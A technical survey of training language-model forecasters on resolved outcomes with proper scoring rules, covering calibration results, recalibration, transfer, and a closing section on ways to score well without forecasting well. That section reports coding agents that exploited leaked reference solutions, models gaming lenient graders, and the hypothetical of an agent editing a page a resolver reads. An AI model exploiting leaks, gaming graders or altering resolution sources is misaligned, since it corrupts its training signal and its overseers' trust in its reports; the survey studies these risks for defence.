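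In a GRPO run that kept the division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%. These shares alone don't show which model was better calibrated, because a forecaster with strong evidence should often give extreme probabilities. But one rationale from the first run included the sentence "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1," and a probability of 1 is too high if the model could be missing something.

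Even without the division, some rationales switched between English and Chinese or broke down into fragments. For the 100,000-question runs, the researchers therefore added penalties for gibberish, stray foreign-language text and missing explanations. These reduced the problem, and 13.1% of forecasts were extreme. The scoring program could also add a bonus for explanation quality, so the reward in these runs was not purely a Brier score.

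### Results with other models and questions

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with the log score. They tested it on 293 human-written Metaculus questions and 500 questions generated from news.

| Forecaster | Brier, Metaculus | ECE, Metaculus | Brier, generated | ECE, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
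| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The training more than halved the calibration error on both sets. Taking the median of seven untrained forecasts made calibration slightly worse, which suggests that the seven forecasts mostly shared the same errors. But the untrained model was a weak baseline, since its Brier score on the Metaculus questions was barely better than the 0.25 it would have gotten by answering 50% every time.

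Mantic started with a stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and trained it with a Brier reward on a service from the company Thinking Machines. The model was tested on questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025, using a log score rescaled so that always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models in the comparison. The probability it typically gave to the actual outcome (the geometric mean) rose from about 65% to 69%. Always answering 18.8%, the share of Yes answers in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

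The model used tools for building a probability distribution and Mantic's research agents, which together improved its score more than training did. Without them, training added only 3 points, and the trained model never reached the score that the untrained one achieved with them.

There are two reasons for caution about Mantic's result. The score combines calibration and discrimination, and Mantic published no separate measure of calibration. The training questions ran until December 2025, months after the test questions, so the model may have learned about events that happened after the dates of its test forecasts.

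Training improved the forecasts of ALPHABET, a system from Ye and colleagues that searches for its own evidence, on two sets of events from March to May 2026. Its Brier score, which adds up squared errors over all possible answers, fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on the Forecast-Dojo benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on FutureX. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771 and 0.680. The share of correct top answers also rose, from 41.6% to 50.5% on Forecast-Dojo and from 51.3% to 57.9% on FutureX, so the improvement did not come only from lower confidence.

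ALPHABET almost matched the Forecast-Dojo score of 0.624 achieved by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model with no special forecasting training. Both did worse than the prediction market. ALPHABET typically gave the actual outcome a probability about a third lower than the market did.

Training on outcomes also improves newer models. Thinking Machines' public recipe, *Forecasting with RL*, uses a Brier reward on 1,024 prediction-market questions. Over 128 training steps, the Brier score of Qwen3.8-27B fell from 0.200 to 0.171 and that of GLM-5.3 from 0.205 to 0.153. Always reporting the training set's base rate would have scored 0.229. The improvement was uneven, with GLM-5.3 scoring 0.175 after 16 steps, 0.194 after 48 and 0.159 after 64. With only 256 validation questions, the choice of stopping point can change the apparent benefit considerably.

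Several of these results come from companies with a commercial interest in them. *Future-as-Label* comes entirely from Lightning Rod Labs, which also led the 2025 study and has a proprietary system for generating training questions. Mantic builds forecasting systems, and Thinking Machines provides the training service. Ye and colleagues work at Georgia Tech and Amazon. Lightning Rod released the data and the trained model from *Future-as-Label*, so others can check its results.

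### When the model must also supply the answer

Many useful questions are open-ended, meaning they don't provide the possible answers as a yes/no question does. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster on questions such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister on July 17, 2025. They started with Qwen3-8B and used about 50,000 questions generated from news, plus 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. For each open-ended question, the model gave one answer and a probability q that the answer was right. Another language model checked the answer against the outcome.

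The researchers compared three rewards:

| Reward | If the answer is right | If it is wrong | Expected value with honest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | p |
| Brier | 2q − q² | −q² | p² |
| Accuracy + Brier | 1 + 2q − q² | −q² | p + p² |

Here p is the true probability that the answer is right, and the model reports its confidence honestly when q = p. The accuracy reward doesn't depend on q, so it gives the model no reason to do this. In the experiment, the accuracy-trained model's average Brier reward was negative, which is lower than the 0 it would have earned by reporting zero confidence in every answer.

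The expected Brier reward is highest when the model gives the most likely answer and reports its confidence honestly, but the reward provides little incentive to find a good answer to a hard question. If more thought raises the chance of being right from 5% to 10%, the expected reward rises from 0.0025 to 0.01, a gain of 0.0075. Going from 80% to 85% on an easier question gains 0.0825, eleven times as much. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0, only 0.0025 less than the expected reward for an answer with a 5% chance of being right. The model trained on this reward answered that way on about 40% of questions.

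When the two rewards are added together, improving from 5% to 10% on the hard question increases the expected reward by 0.0575, nearly eight times as much as with the Brier reward alone. Reporting honest confidence still maximizes the expected reward, because the added term doesn't depend on q. With the combined reward, the model answered "Unknown" on only about 4% of questions. It was more accurate than the model trained on the Brier reward and had an equally good Brier score on the validation questions.

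The Brier reward in this experiment already includes a reward for being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes an algebraically identical reward as correctness plus a Brier score. It proves that this reward favors the answer most likely to be right, and that replacing the Brier part with the log score can break this property. With the log score, an honest 50% answer has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which gets a reward of 0.

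*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that poorly designed confidence rewards reduced accuracy compared with training for accuracy alone, and that the loss was concentrated on harder questions.

On 302 later questions, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a model about fifteen times its size, though some larger models gave more correct answers. Part of its improvement came from being less confident when wrong. For example, one validation question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by July 30, 2025 (the answer was India). Before training, the model answered South Korea with 85% confidence. After 400 training steps, it was still wrong, but its confidence, inferred from its score, had fallen to 60%.

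### Five scoring rules on the same model

The choice of scoring rule matters less than the choice to train on outcomes. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, by researchers at Lightning Rod Labs with Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, compared five strictly proper rules as rewards for gpt-oss-120b. Every run used GRPO without division and the same 7,076 training questions, which had horizons of 7 to 90 days. The model forecast each of the 965 test questions five times.

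Three of the rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two come from the beta family, which sets how much each part of the probability scale counts. In terms of Savage's convex curve φ, the weight at a probability q is the curve's second derivative, φ″(q). The Brier score has the same weight everywhere, and the log score has weight 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows toward 0 and 1. For the beta scores, the weight is proportional to

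q^(α−1) · (1 − q)^(β−1).

Beta(2,8) gives most weight to low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) gives most weight to probabilities near 50%.

The table includes AUC, a measure of discrimination. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't.

| Reward | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
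| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Models trained with each of the five rewards had significantly better Brier scores than the untrained model. For comparison, always reporting the test set's base rate of 28.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.204. The log reward produced the lowest calibration error, and the Brier reward produced the best discrimination.

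Beta(8,8) barely improved calibration, probably because its weight at 5% is about a hundred-thousandth of its weight at 50%. A model trained on it incurs almost no penalty for failing to distinguish a 2% event from an 8% one, which matters when most events in the question set don't happen.

The smaller differences between rules are less reliable, because each result in the table comes from a single training run. The researchers repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds each. The log reward still had the lower average ECE, 0.043 against 0.066, but the ranges overlapped (0.031 to 0.063 for log, 0.059 to 0.073 for Brier). Both rewards averaged an AUC of 0.7395, so the Brier reward's lead in discrimination disappeared. The log-trained models even had a slightly better average Brier score than the Brier-trained ones.

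The ranking also depends on how many forecasts are used per question. With one instead of five, Beta(2,8) had the lowest ECE and Brier score. On 965 questions spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected ECE of roughly 0.03 by chance, so a difference between 0.043 and 0.057 deserves little weight.

The researchers fitted a statistical model that splits the improvement into changes in bias, information and noise. Bias is the tendency to forecast too high or too low on average, information is the part of the forecasts that tracks outcomes, and noise is variation that doesn't. With the log reward, less bias lowered the estimated Brier score by 6.1%, less noise by 2.6% and more information by 1.3%. With the Brier reward, less bias lowered it by 5.8%, less noise by 0.4% and more information by 3.7%. The repeated runs also showed more information with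 the Brier reward and less noise with the log reward.

About 60% of the estimated improvement with either reward therefore came from correcting the average probability. The untrained model gave too many high probabilities, and training lowered them. This is useful, but learning that most of these events don't happen requires much less skill than learning which ones do.

### Recalibrating without training

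A developer can correct a model's probabilities after it has made its forecasts. The simplest method uses the bins from the ECE calculation. If forecasts in a bin average 40% and 25% of the events happen, the developer subtracts 15 percentage points from each forecast in that bin. Correcting every bin this way lowers the mean Brier score by the miscalibration term in Murphy's formula, which is never less than ECE². The square of an untrained model's published ECE is therefore the least that this correction would have lowered its mean Brier score on the test questions.

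| Test | Untrained Brier score | With bins corrected, at most | Trained Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.207 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3-32B, Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.200 | 0.179 |
| Qwen3-32B, generated questions | 0.243 | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| gpt-oss-120b, log reward | 0.186 | 0.174 | 0.165 |

By this calculation, recalibration would have provided at least 30% of the improvement in the Polymarket study and roughly 60% to 70% in the others. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of recalibration, because the correction was fitted to the same test outcomes used to score it. The gain would be smaller on new questions. None of the three studies included a recalibrated version of the untrained model, so they don't show how much training adds beyond recalibration.

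In practice, developers often use Platt scaling, which replaces a forecast r with

σ(a · ln(r / (1 − r)) + b).

The number b moves all forecasts up or down, and a makes them more or less extreme. A developer fits both to resolved questions. As long as a is positive, discrimination doesn't change.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) is the clearest test of this. It asked models how likely a biological hypothesis was to be true, given the results of up to 16 related experiments. After Platt scaling, the untrained models were almost as well calibrated as the trained ones. They were still worse at discrimination, with an AUC of 0.737 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.752 for Claude Opus 5, compared with 0.820 for the best trained model.

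The researchers, most of whom work at Edison Scientific, point out that recalibration also needs known outcomes. But it needs far fewer than training does, because it fits two numbers instead of a model's weights. For a developer with a few hundred resolved questions, that may be reason enough to choose recalibration over training on outcomes.

Recalibration can also make forecasts worse if the developer doesn't fit it to data. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested a version with a fixed at √3 and b at zero, on the theory that language models hedge too much. This turns a 70% forecast into 81%. The mean Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542, and forecasts for questions and their negations became less consistent with each other.

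Recalibration also needs to be fitted and tested on different questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to past forecasts and tested it on forecasts left out of the fit, but other forecasts of the same question could remain in the fitting data. The paper warns that its results may therefore be optimistic.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that recalibration helped models trained with ordinary GRPO on classification tasks. Training that rewarded calibration usually helped more, and combining it with recalibration tended to give the best results.

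Some outcome-trained forecasters still need their stated confidence corrected. Sarfati and colleagues found that Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developers had trained with reinforcement learning, was accurate but overconfident. Small classifiers that read the model's internal activations estimated its chance of being right much better than its stated confidence did. The same method worked on two GLM models whose weights the researchers left unchanged. The activations of these models apparently contained information about their reliability that was missing from their stated probabilities.

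### Whether calibration carries over

Ideally, a model trained on news questions would also be calibrated on other subjects. Damani and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on questions with known answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a reading task that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, then tested it on six other question sets in areas such as math, science and trivia.

| Method | ECE, training task | ECE, six other tasks |
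|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy reward | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy reward, with a separate confidence model | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy and Brier reward | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task and roughly halved it on the others. Damani and colleagues caution that the remaining error is often high. An ECE of 0.21 means stated confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 percentage points on average. On unfamiliar tasks, the model also gave mutually exclusive answers probabilities that added to more than 100%. The confidence model, trained afterward on right and wrong answers, came close to the same result without changing the model that answered the questions.

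OpenForecaster provides evidence of transfer in the other direction. After training on forecasting questions, it was better calibrated on standard tests of factual knowledge, science and general reasoning. Its forecasts for events as late as 2028 also became more consistent. They were less likely to change when someone reworded the question, and a measure of contradictions that a bettor could exploit fell by 44%. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, so this doesn't show that the model became better at long-range forecasting.

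Training transferred less well between types of forecasting question. Chandak and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes/no questions, on 20,000 open-ended ones, or on 10,000 of each. Open-ended training raised the average Brier reward on open-ended questions from −0.009 to 0.086, while yes/no training raised it only to 0.004. Training only on open-ended questions didn't help with yes/no questions from Metaculus. Training on the mixture gave the best balance between the two types.

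The benefit can also disappear when the model gets its evidence differently after training. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method, which supplies a fixed set of articles, and then let the model search for itself. Its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo, although the confidence intervals overlap. The trained model used its search and reading tools 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model.

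Igoe and colleagues separated calibration from discrimination by training a model on two areas of biology and testing it on a third. Calibration carried over, but discrimination did not. However, half the hypotheses in every set were true by design, so the model may have carried over little more than that base rate.

Forecasting questions have no such fixed base rate. In the comparison of scoring rules, 27% of training questions and 28.5% of test questions resolved Yes, so a model could improve its calibration by learning that rate. If 60% of a new set of questions resolved Yes, relying on the learned rate would make its forecasts too low. Xu and colleagues warn that rewards based only on outcomes can encourage models to rely on base rates. Testing on a set with a deliberately different share of Yes answers would show how serious the problem is.

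### The missing comparison with human ratings

No recent experiment appears to have trained the same forecaster on human ratings and on outcomes. The 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues included direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it describes no human raters.

Comparisons with untrained models don't fill this gap. "Untrained" here means only that the model had no special training in forecasting. Developers had already tuned most of these models to be useful assistants, probably with some help from human preferences. But those preferences are little evidence of how people would rate forecasts, because people who choose between two chatbot answers are rarely judging probabilities of future events.

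Some of the outcome-trained models' advantage over untrained models may come from practice on thousands of forecasting questions, which training on human ratings of forecasts would also provide. With either reward, a model could learn to read resolution criteria, use the articles in the prompt and give fewer high probabilities. Raters could teach the last of these if they know that most headline events don't happen.

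Differences in size, training data and reasoning ability also confound comparisons with preference-tuned models such as o1. When a small outcome-trained model beats a larger assistant, we learn that specialized training can make up for size, but not how the small model would have performed if it had been trained on human ratings of its forecasts instead.

A fair experiment would train several copies of one model on the same questions and articles, for the same number of updates. One copy would receive a Brier reward. Another would learn from a reward model trained on ratings from people who read the forecasts and rationales without knowing the outcomes. A third would be rewarded only for giving a readable probability, to measure the effect of practice alone. Each condition would need several seeds, because changing the seed alone moved ECE by 0.03 among the models trained with the log score.

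In the comparison of scoring rules, 965 test questions were enough to measure the log-trained model's advantage over the untrained one, 0.021 in Brier score, to within about 0.009. A similar number would probably be enough to detect a difference of that size between training on ratings and training on outcomes.

The researchers should then recalibrate every copy on a separate set of resolved questions. If the copy trained on ratings then scored as well as the others, the ratings would mainly have distorted its probability scale, which a developer could correct with relatively few outcomes. If it still scored worse, the ratings would have made it worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, which recalibration can't fix.

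## Ways to earn a good score without forecasting well

A model can get a better score without becoming a better forecaster. Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets its best expected score by reporting honestly, but only if its report doesn't affect the question, the outcome or the resolver. This guarantee doesn't cover where the model got its information or how the developer chose the questions. It fails if the resolver makes mistakes, if only the top forecaster earns a reward, or if the forecast changes the event.

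### Leaked answers

If a model reads that an event has already happened, its honest report is 100%. A proper score then rewards it for looking up the answer, which it can't do for events that are still in the future. Developers use temporal masking to hide later information from the model, but search engines' date filters miss much of it.

Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organization, with results limited to January through September 2024. One result was dated January 14 but mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel Committee announced that October. The site had probably updated the page and kept the old date. A present-day search engine's ranking can also leak information, even if the pages it returns contain nothing written after the cutoff. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the Wuhan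 Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, measured how much this matters. They recorded what search services returned for prediction-market questions that were still open in September 2026. They repeated the searches for 60 of these questions after settlement, using each service's filter to exclude pages published after the original search. Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from the results.

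| Search results | Questions whose results all but stated the outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded while the question was open (Tavily) | 10% | 0.224 |
| Filtered afterward, Serper | 43% | 0.194 |
| Filtered afterward, Tavily | 60% | 0.137 |
| Filtered afterward, Exa | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% in the top row is mostly false alarms and outcomes that were already clear when the researchers recorded the results. Exa's filter removed every page the service had dated after the cutoff, but 61% of its results had no date, and the filter let those through. With Exa's results, the model's Brier score was less than half the market's score of 0.176 on the full set of questions.

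Even a partial leak of the outcome can raise a score a lot. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as something that moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from its leak-free value to the outcome. This multiplies the error by 1 − w and the Brier loss by (1 − w)². Suppose the leak-free forecast is 40% and the event happens, for a loss of 0.36. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the loss falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

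Such leaks are hard to detect from scores. The usual check compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its knowledge cutoff. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison for five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did better on the older questions. A model knows more about the period around its cutoff, and its scores fall as that knowledge becomes outdated, just as they would with leakage. To distinguish the two causes, a developer needs an outside reference, such as a similar model known to have no leak, or a sudden jump in the score exactly at the cutoff.

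Questions can also contain their own answers. When Chandak and colleagues generated questions from news articles, more than 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. The researchers then used a language model to rewrite the passages that revealed answers, and deleted any questions that still revealed them. Training on the remaining questions improved the forecasts.

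Training can also leak information about outcomes. A model that has trained on the result of an election has a strong hint about who won the primaries. In their 2025 Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues used each question once, in date order, because on a second pass the model would already have trained on later outcomes. Paleka and colleagues point out that date order trains the model only on short-range forecasting, because it has always already trained on events from shortly before the question. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order, so this leak may be small in practice.

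### Keeping the answers out

The safest approach is to keep the model off the live web. *FutureSim* (2026), a simulated environment for testing forecasters, found that the date filters of commercial search services leaked later information, so it gives its agents a fixed archive of articles instead. The software that ranks the articles finished training in mid-2025, so later events can't affect its rankings. Chandak and colleagues also use a fixed archive and leave out articles from the last month before each question resolves.

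Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let their model search the web during training so that it would learn how to search. Every result passes through three filters. The first blocks prediction-market sites and copies of them. The second removes pages and individual lines with information from after the cutoff. The third uses the language model Claude Haiku to check whether what remains gives away the outcome. Such filters can miss leaks. An audit in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* flagged at least one search result as a leak for 14 of the 76 questions that used web search.

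It isn't clear whether forecasters learn to seek out leaks, but coding agents do use them. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that agents in training found reference solutions in a project's version history and in leftover files. In one early run, they did this in 12% of all attempts and 43% of the attempts that earned a reward. Afifi and colleagues' forecaster, by contrast, searched less after training, and its average fell from 3.8 searches per rollout to 2.25.

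A model can also score well by copying a market price. That is fine for someone who only wants an accurate probability, but it doesn't help with questions that have no market. When Afifi and colleagues let models see the price, their Brier scores ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, close to the market's 0.189. Without the price, the trained model scored 0.254, level with the best commercial model in the test but slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always answering 50%. The commercial models' scores worsened by 0.055 to 0.075 without the price, several times the largest improvement the researchers got from training.

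A leaked price is most harmful when it is also the training label. Levy found the exact price, or a figure close to it, in 8 of the 1,024 evidence summaries used in the price experiments, too few to explain the results.

### Patterns in the questions

Strict filters also remove legitimate evidence, and a model can score well without it. In one rollout that Afifi and colleagues published, the model had to forecast, as of June 11, 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filters rejected two pages it tried to read, and one of its searches returned a single article, from August 2024. The model ended up reasoning about what Trump would do "if elected 2024." It answered 20%, the question resolved No, and the Brier loss was only 0.04.

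Most forecasting questions resolve No. Yes answers made up 27% of the training set in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, 29% of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, and about 30% on Metaculus. In the first study, correcting the average forecast accounted for more than half of the improvement.

The base rate is the honest forecast for a model with no other evidence, so changing the scoring rule wouldn't help. Test questions usually come from the same source as training questions, so the test also rewards reporting the base rate.

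Questions generated from news can have the opposite bias, because newspapers rarely report that something didn't happen. Paleka and colleagues cite a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this beforehand, and the answer was Yes. They estimate that more than 90% of the questions in the same dataset are too specific in this way, though they call the judgment subjective. A model trained on such questions could learn that strangely detailed events tend to happen.

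To test for such patterns, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on the questions alone, with no news articles. It was up to 80% accurate on the same dataset. When they generated new questions with a better model and better instructions, it still chose the right answer out of four 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes/no questions written by people, where guessing would be right half the time, it was right 55% of the time for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold. The test takes little compute, so developers can run it before training. Some of the accuracy may come from general knowledge, but a result like 80% means that far too many answers can be guessed from the questions alone.

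Developers often remove easy questions, and doing so can create a new pattern in the data. Afifi and colleagues keep a question only if its market price on the forecast date was between 10% and 90%. This rule doesn't use the outcome, so it doesn't favor either answer. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes events where the market price already implied a probability near 100% for what then happened. Events where the price was equally extreme but wrong can stay in. Suppose traders give each of 100 events a 97% chance, and 97 of them happen. Removing those 97 leaves three events, none of which happened. A model trained on those three would learn to distrust strong evidence. The effect on the whole dataset depends on how many such events it contains.

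Lopsided questions also make scores hard to compare. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the questions have a 50% chance of Yes and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but answers 50% on every other question has a Brier score of 0.125. Another forecaster, who answers 5% on every rare-event question but lowers the Brier score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better overall score of about 0.10. Training on this mixture with the Brier reward would give a model little reward for getting better at rare events, even if those are the ones its users care about.

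### Mistakes and loopholes in resolution

Automatic resolvers resolve a few percent of questions incorrectly. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9% for theirs, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Paleka and colleagues cite a rate of 1% to 5% for another generated dataset.

The forecaster can learn the resolver's habits from its answers, such as a tendency to miss events that the press doesn't cover. If the resolver wrongly marks No for a fifth of the uncovered events that happen, uncovered events with a 50% chance of happening resolve Yes only 40% of the time, and a forecast of 40% earns the best average reward. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel et al.) argues that resolver errors only add noise, because the resolver never sees the forecasts, but the forecaster needs only the resolver's answers to learn this bias.

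Adding more resolvers helps only if they make different mistakes. Two of Bosse and colleagues' three Gemini agents had identical instructions and disagreed on 70 of the 1,499 questions. Each disagreed with the third agent, which had different instructions, on about 100. The agents also tended to accept the short previews in search results without checking whether the resolution criteria allowed the source. Anyone who can change what a search preview shows could exploit this.

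Random errors in resolving questions also change which forecast scores best. If a resolver reverses 2% of answers, even a near-certain forecast is sometimes marked wrong, and the log score then imposes a huge penalty. Paleka and colleagues derived a formula for this effect when true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a 2% error rate, it implies that a forecaster who never goes below 3.8% or above 96.2% gets a better average log score than one who always reports the true probability.

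Open-ended questions make it harder to keep the forecaster's writing away from the resolver, because another language model has to read an answer such as "Geoffrey Hinton" to decide whether it matches the outcome. Chandak and colleagues checked their graders by hand and found them right at least 95% of the time. A forecaster could in principle learn which vague answers a grader tends to accept, but the study doesn't report that this happened. In *Maco-RL*, a language model that graded agents was too tolerant of invalid tool use, and this leniency contributed to repeated collapses in the reward during training.

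People have manipulated question resolutions, or been accused of it, when money was at stake. In March 2025, a Polymarket question about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April resolved Yes, although the two countries had not reached a deal. Holders of the crypto token UMA vote on disputed Polymarket questions, and users accused one large holder of swinging the vote. In November 2025, someone made an unauthorized change to the Institute for the Study of War's map of the front line in Ukraine, shortly before a Polymarket question that relied on the map was due to resolve. The news site 404 Media reported on the apparent connection.

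If Polymarket resolves a question incorrectly, a developer who trains on its outcomes will train on a false label. A model trained on past events can't cause such errors, but an agent that trains on live questions and can post to websites might learn to change a page that the resolver reads. No published forecasting experiment has reported this.

### Rewarding only the winner

A contest that pays only the top forecaster encourages gambling, even if it ranks forecasters by a proper score. Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) that people who care about their rank have a reason to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

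Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a series of coin flips. A hidden toss of a fair coin determines in advance whether all the flips have a two-thirds chance of heads or all have a two-thirds chance of tails. Before the first flip, the honest forecast of heads is 50% for every flip. The table gives the expected log score per flip.

| Forecast for every flip | If the coins favor heads | If the coins favor tails | Average |
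|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 heads | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 heads | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 heads | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but almost never wins if there are many flips, because one of the two gamblers has guessed right. In a real tournament, an election that affects dozens of questions can have the same effect as the hidden coin. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers to "maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each one as accurate as possible.

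Some training methods create the same incentive. Suppose a model gives forecasts of 50%, 70% and 90% for events with a true probability of 70%, and the developer trains it to imitate only the best-scoring forecast on each question. The best-scoring forecast is 90% when the event happens and 50% when it doesn't, so the model never imitates the correct forecast, and the forecasts it does imitate average 78%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which has a similar effect when groups are small. This is the only form of the problem that researchers have clearly observed in trained forecasters.

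Choosing among finished models can also favor models that gamble. If a developer tests twenty models on one period and keeps the top one, that model may have scored best because it was overconfident in the right direction. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods. They also doubt that current models gamble deliberately across questions, because the models' answers are too inconsistent.

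Contests can avoid the problem with a lottery, as Witkowski and colleagues proposed in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. Each question has its own draw, and a forecaster's chance of winning it rises in proportion to their score relative to the others. The prize goes to whoever wins the most draws. With two forecasters and a Brier score, the chance of winning a draw is one half plus half the difference in score. Against an honest forecast of 70%, a forecaster who reports 90% wins 54% of the draws when the event happens and 34% when it doesn't. If the true probability is 70%, that forecaster wins 48% of draws overall, compared with 50% for reporting honestly. Honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if the questions are independent, so the guarantee doesn't cover questions that depend on the same election.

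### Forecasts that change the event

A published forecast can affect what it predicts. If a trusted model assigns a high probability to a bank's failure, depositors may withdraw their money and make it more likely. Researchers call such forecasts performative.

Suppose that publishing a report r gives the event a probability of 0.1 + 0.8r. The only report that turns out to be correct is 0.5, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The expected Brier loss of any report is

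(0.1 + 0.8r)(1 − r)² + (0.9 − 0.8r)r² = 0.1 + 0.6 · r(1 − r).

The expected loss is largest at r = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and smallest at r = 0 and r = 1, where it is 0.1. The only accurate report, 0.5, is therefore the worst one for the forecaster. A report of 1 is slightly wrong, because the event then has a probability of 0.9, but it makes the event much more predictable than a report of 0.5 does. This lowers the unavoidable part of the loss from 0.25 to 0.09, while the error adds only 0.01.

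When the forecast has less influence on the outcome, the report with the lowest expected loss is closer to the accurate one. If the probability is 0.6 + 0.2r, the accurate report is 0.75 and the report with the lowest expected loss is about 0.83. *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) shows that, for yes/no questions, a developer who can put a limit on the forecast's influence can design a scoring rule whose best report is as close to accurate as desired. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can do this.

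The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a different solution, called a counterfactual oracle. A random draw occasionally hides the forecast from everyone, and the model earns a reward only in those cases. The model then has no reason to influence the event, because a forecast that nobody reads can't affect what happens. But it learns to predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, which may be the wrong probability for the people who do see it. It also learns slowly, because if the draw hides only 1% of forecasts, the other outcomes provide no reward.

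Forecasts can change the outcomes used for training when a developer deploys a forecaster, people act on its forecasts, and the developer then trains it further on the results. Xu and colleagues list this feedback as a problem for future research to solve. Training on past events avoids it, since no forecast can change what has already happened. Most experiments in this field train on past events, including those in *Future-as-Label*, which did not evaluate feedback from deployed forecasts. Live training is also safe if nobody sees or acts on the forecasts before the questions resolve.

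Even then, the result depends on which forecasts earn the reward. Suppose the developer publishes one forecast and uses the outcome to score other, unpublished rollouts. In the earlier example, publishing 0.9 gives the event a probability of 0.82, so the best unpublished report is 0.82. If the developer publishes 0.82 next time, the best report becomes 0.756, and further rounds move it toward 0.5. Training pushes the model toward 0 or 1 only if the published forecast itself earns a reward for the outcome it helped to cause. No one has yet reported this problem in a trained forecasting model.

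### How human ratings compare

Human ratings don't use the outcome, which protects them from some of these exploits.

| Exploit | Seen in trained forecasters? | Exposure of human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Yes | Low, unless raters know the outcome |
| Patterns in the questions | Yes | Lower, if raters check the rationale |
| Resolver errors | Not reported | None |
| Rewarding only the winner | Yes, through GRPO's division | Depends on what raters prefer |
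| Influencing the event | No | None, but the model can influence the rater |

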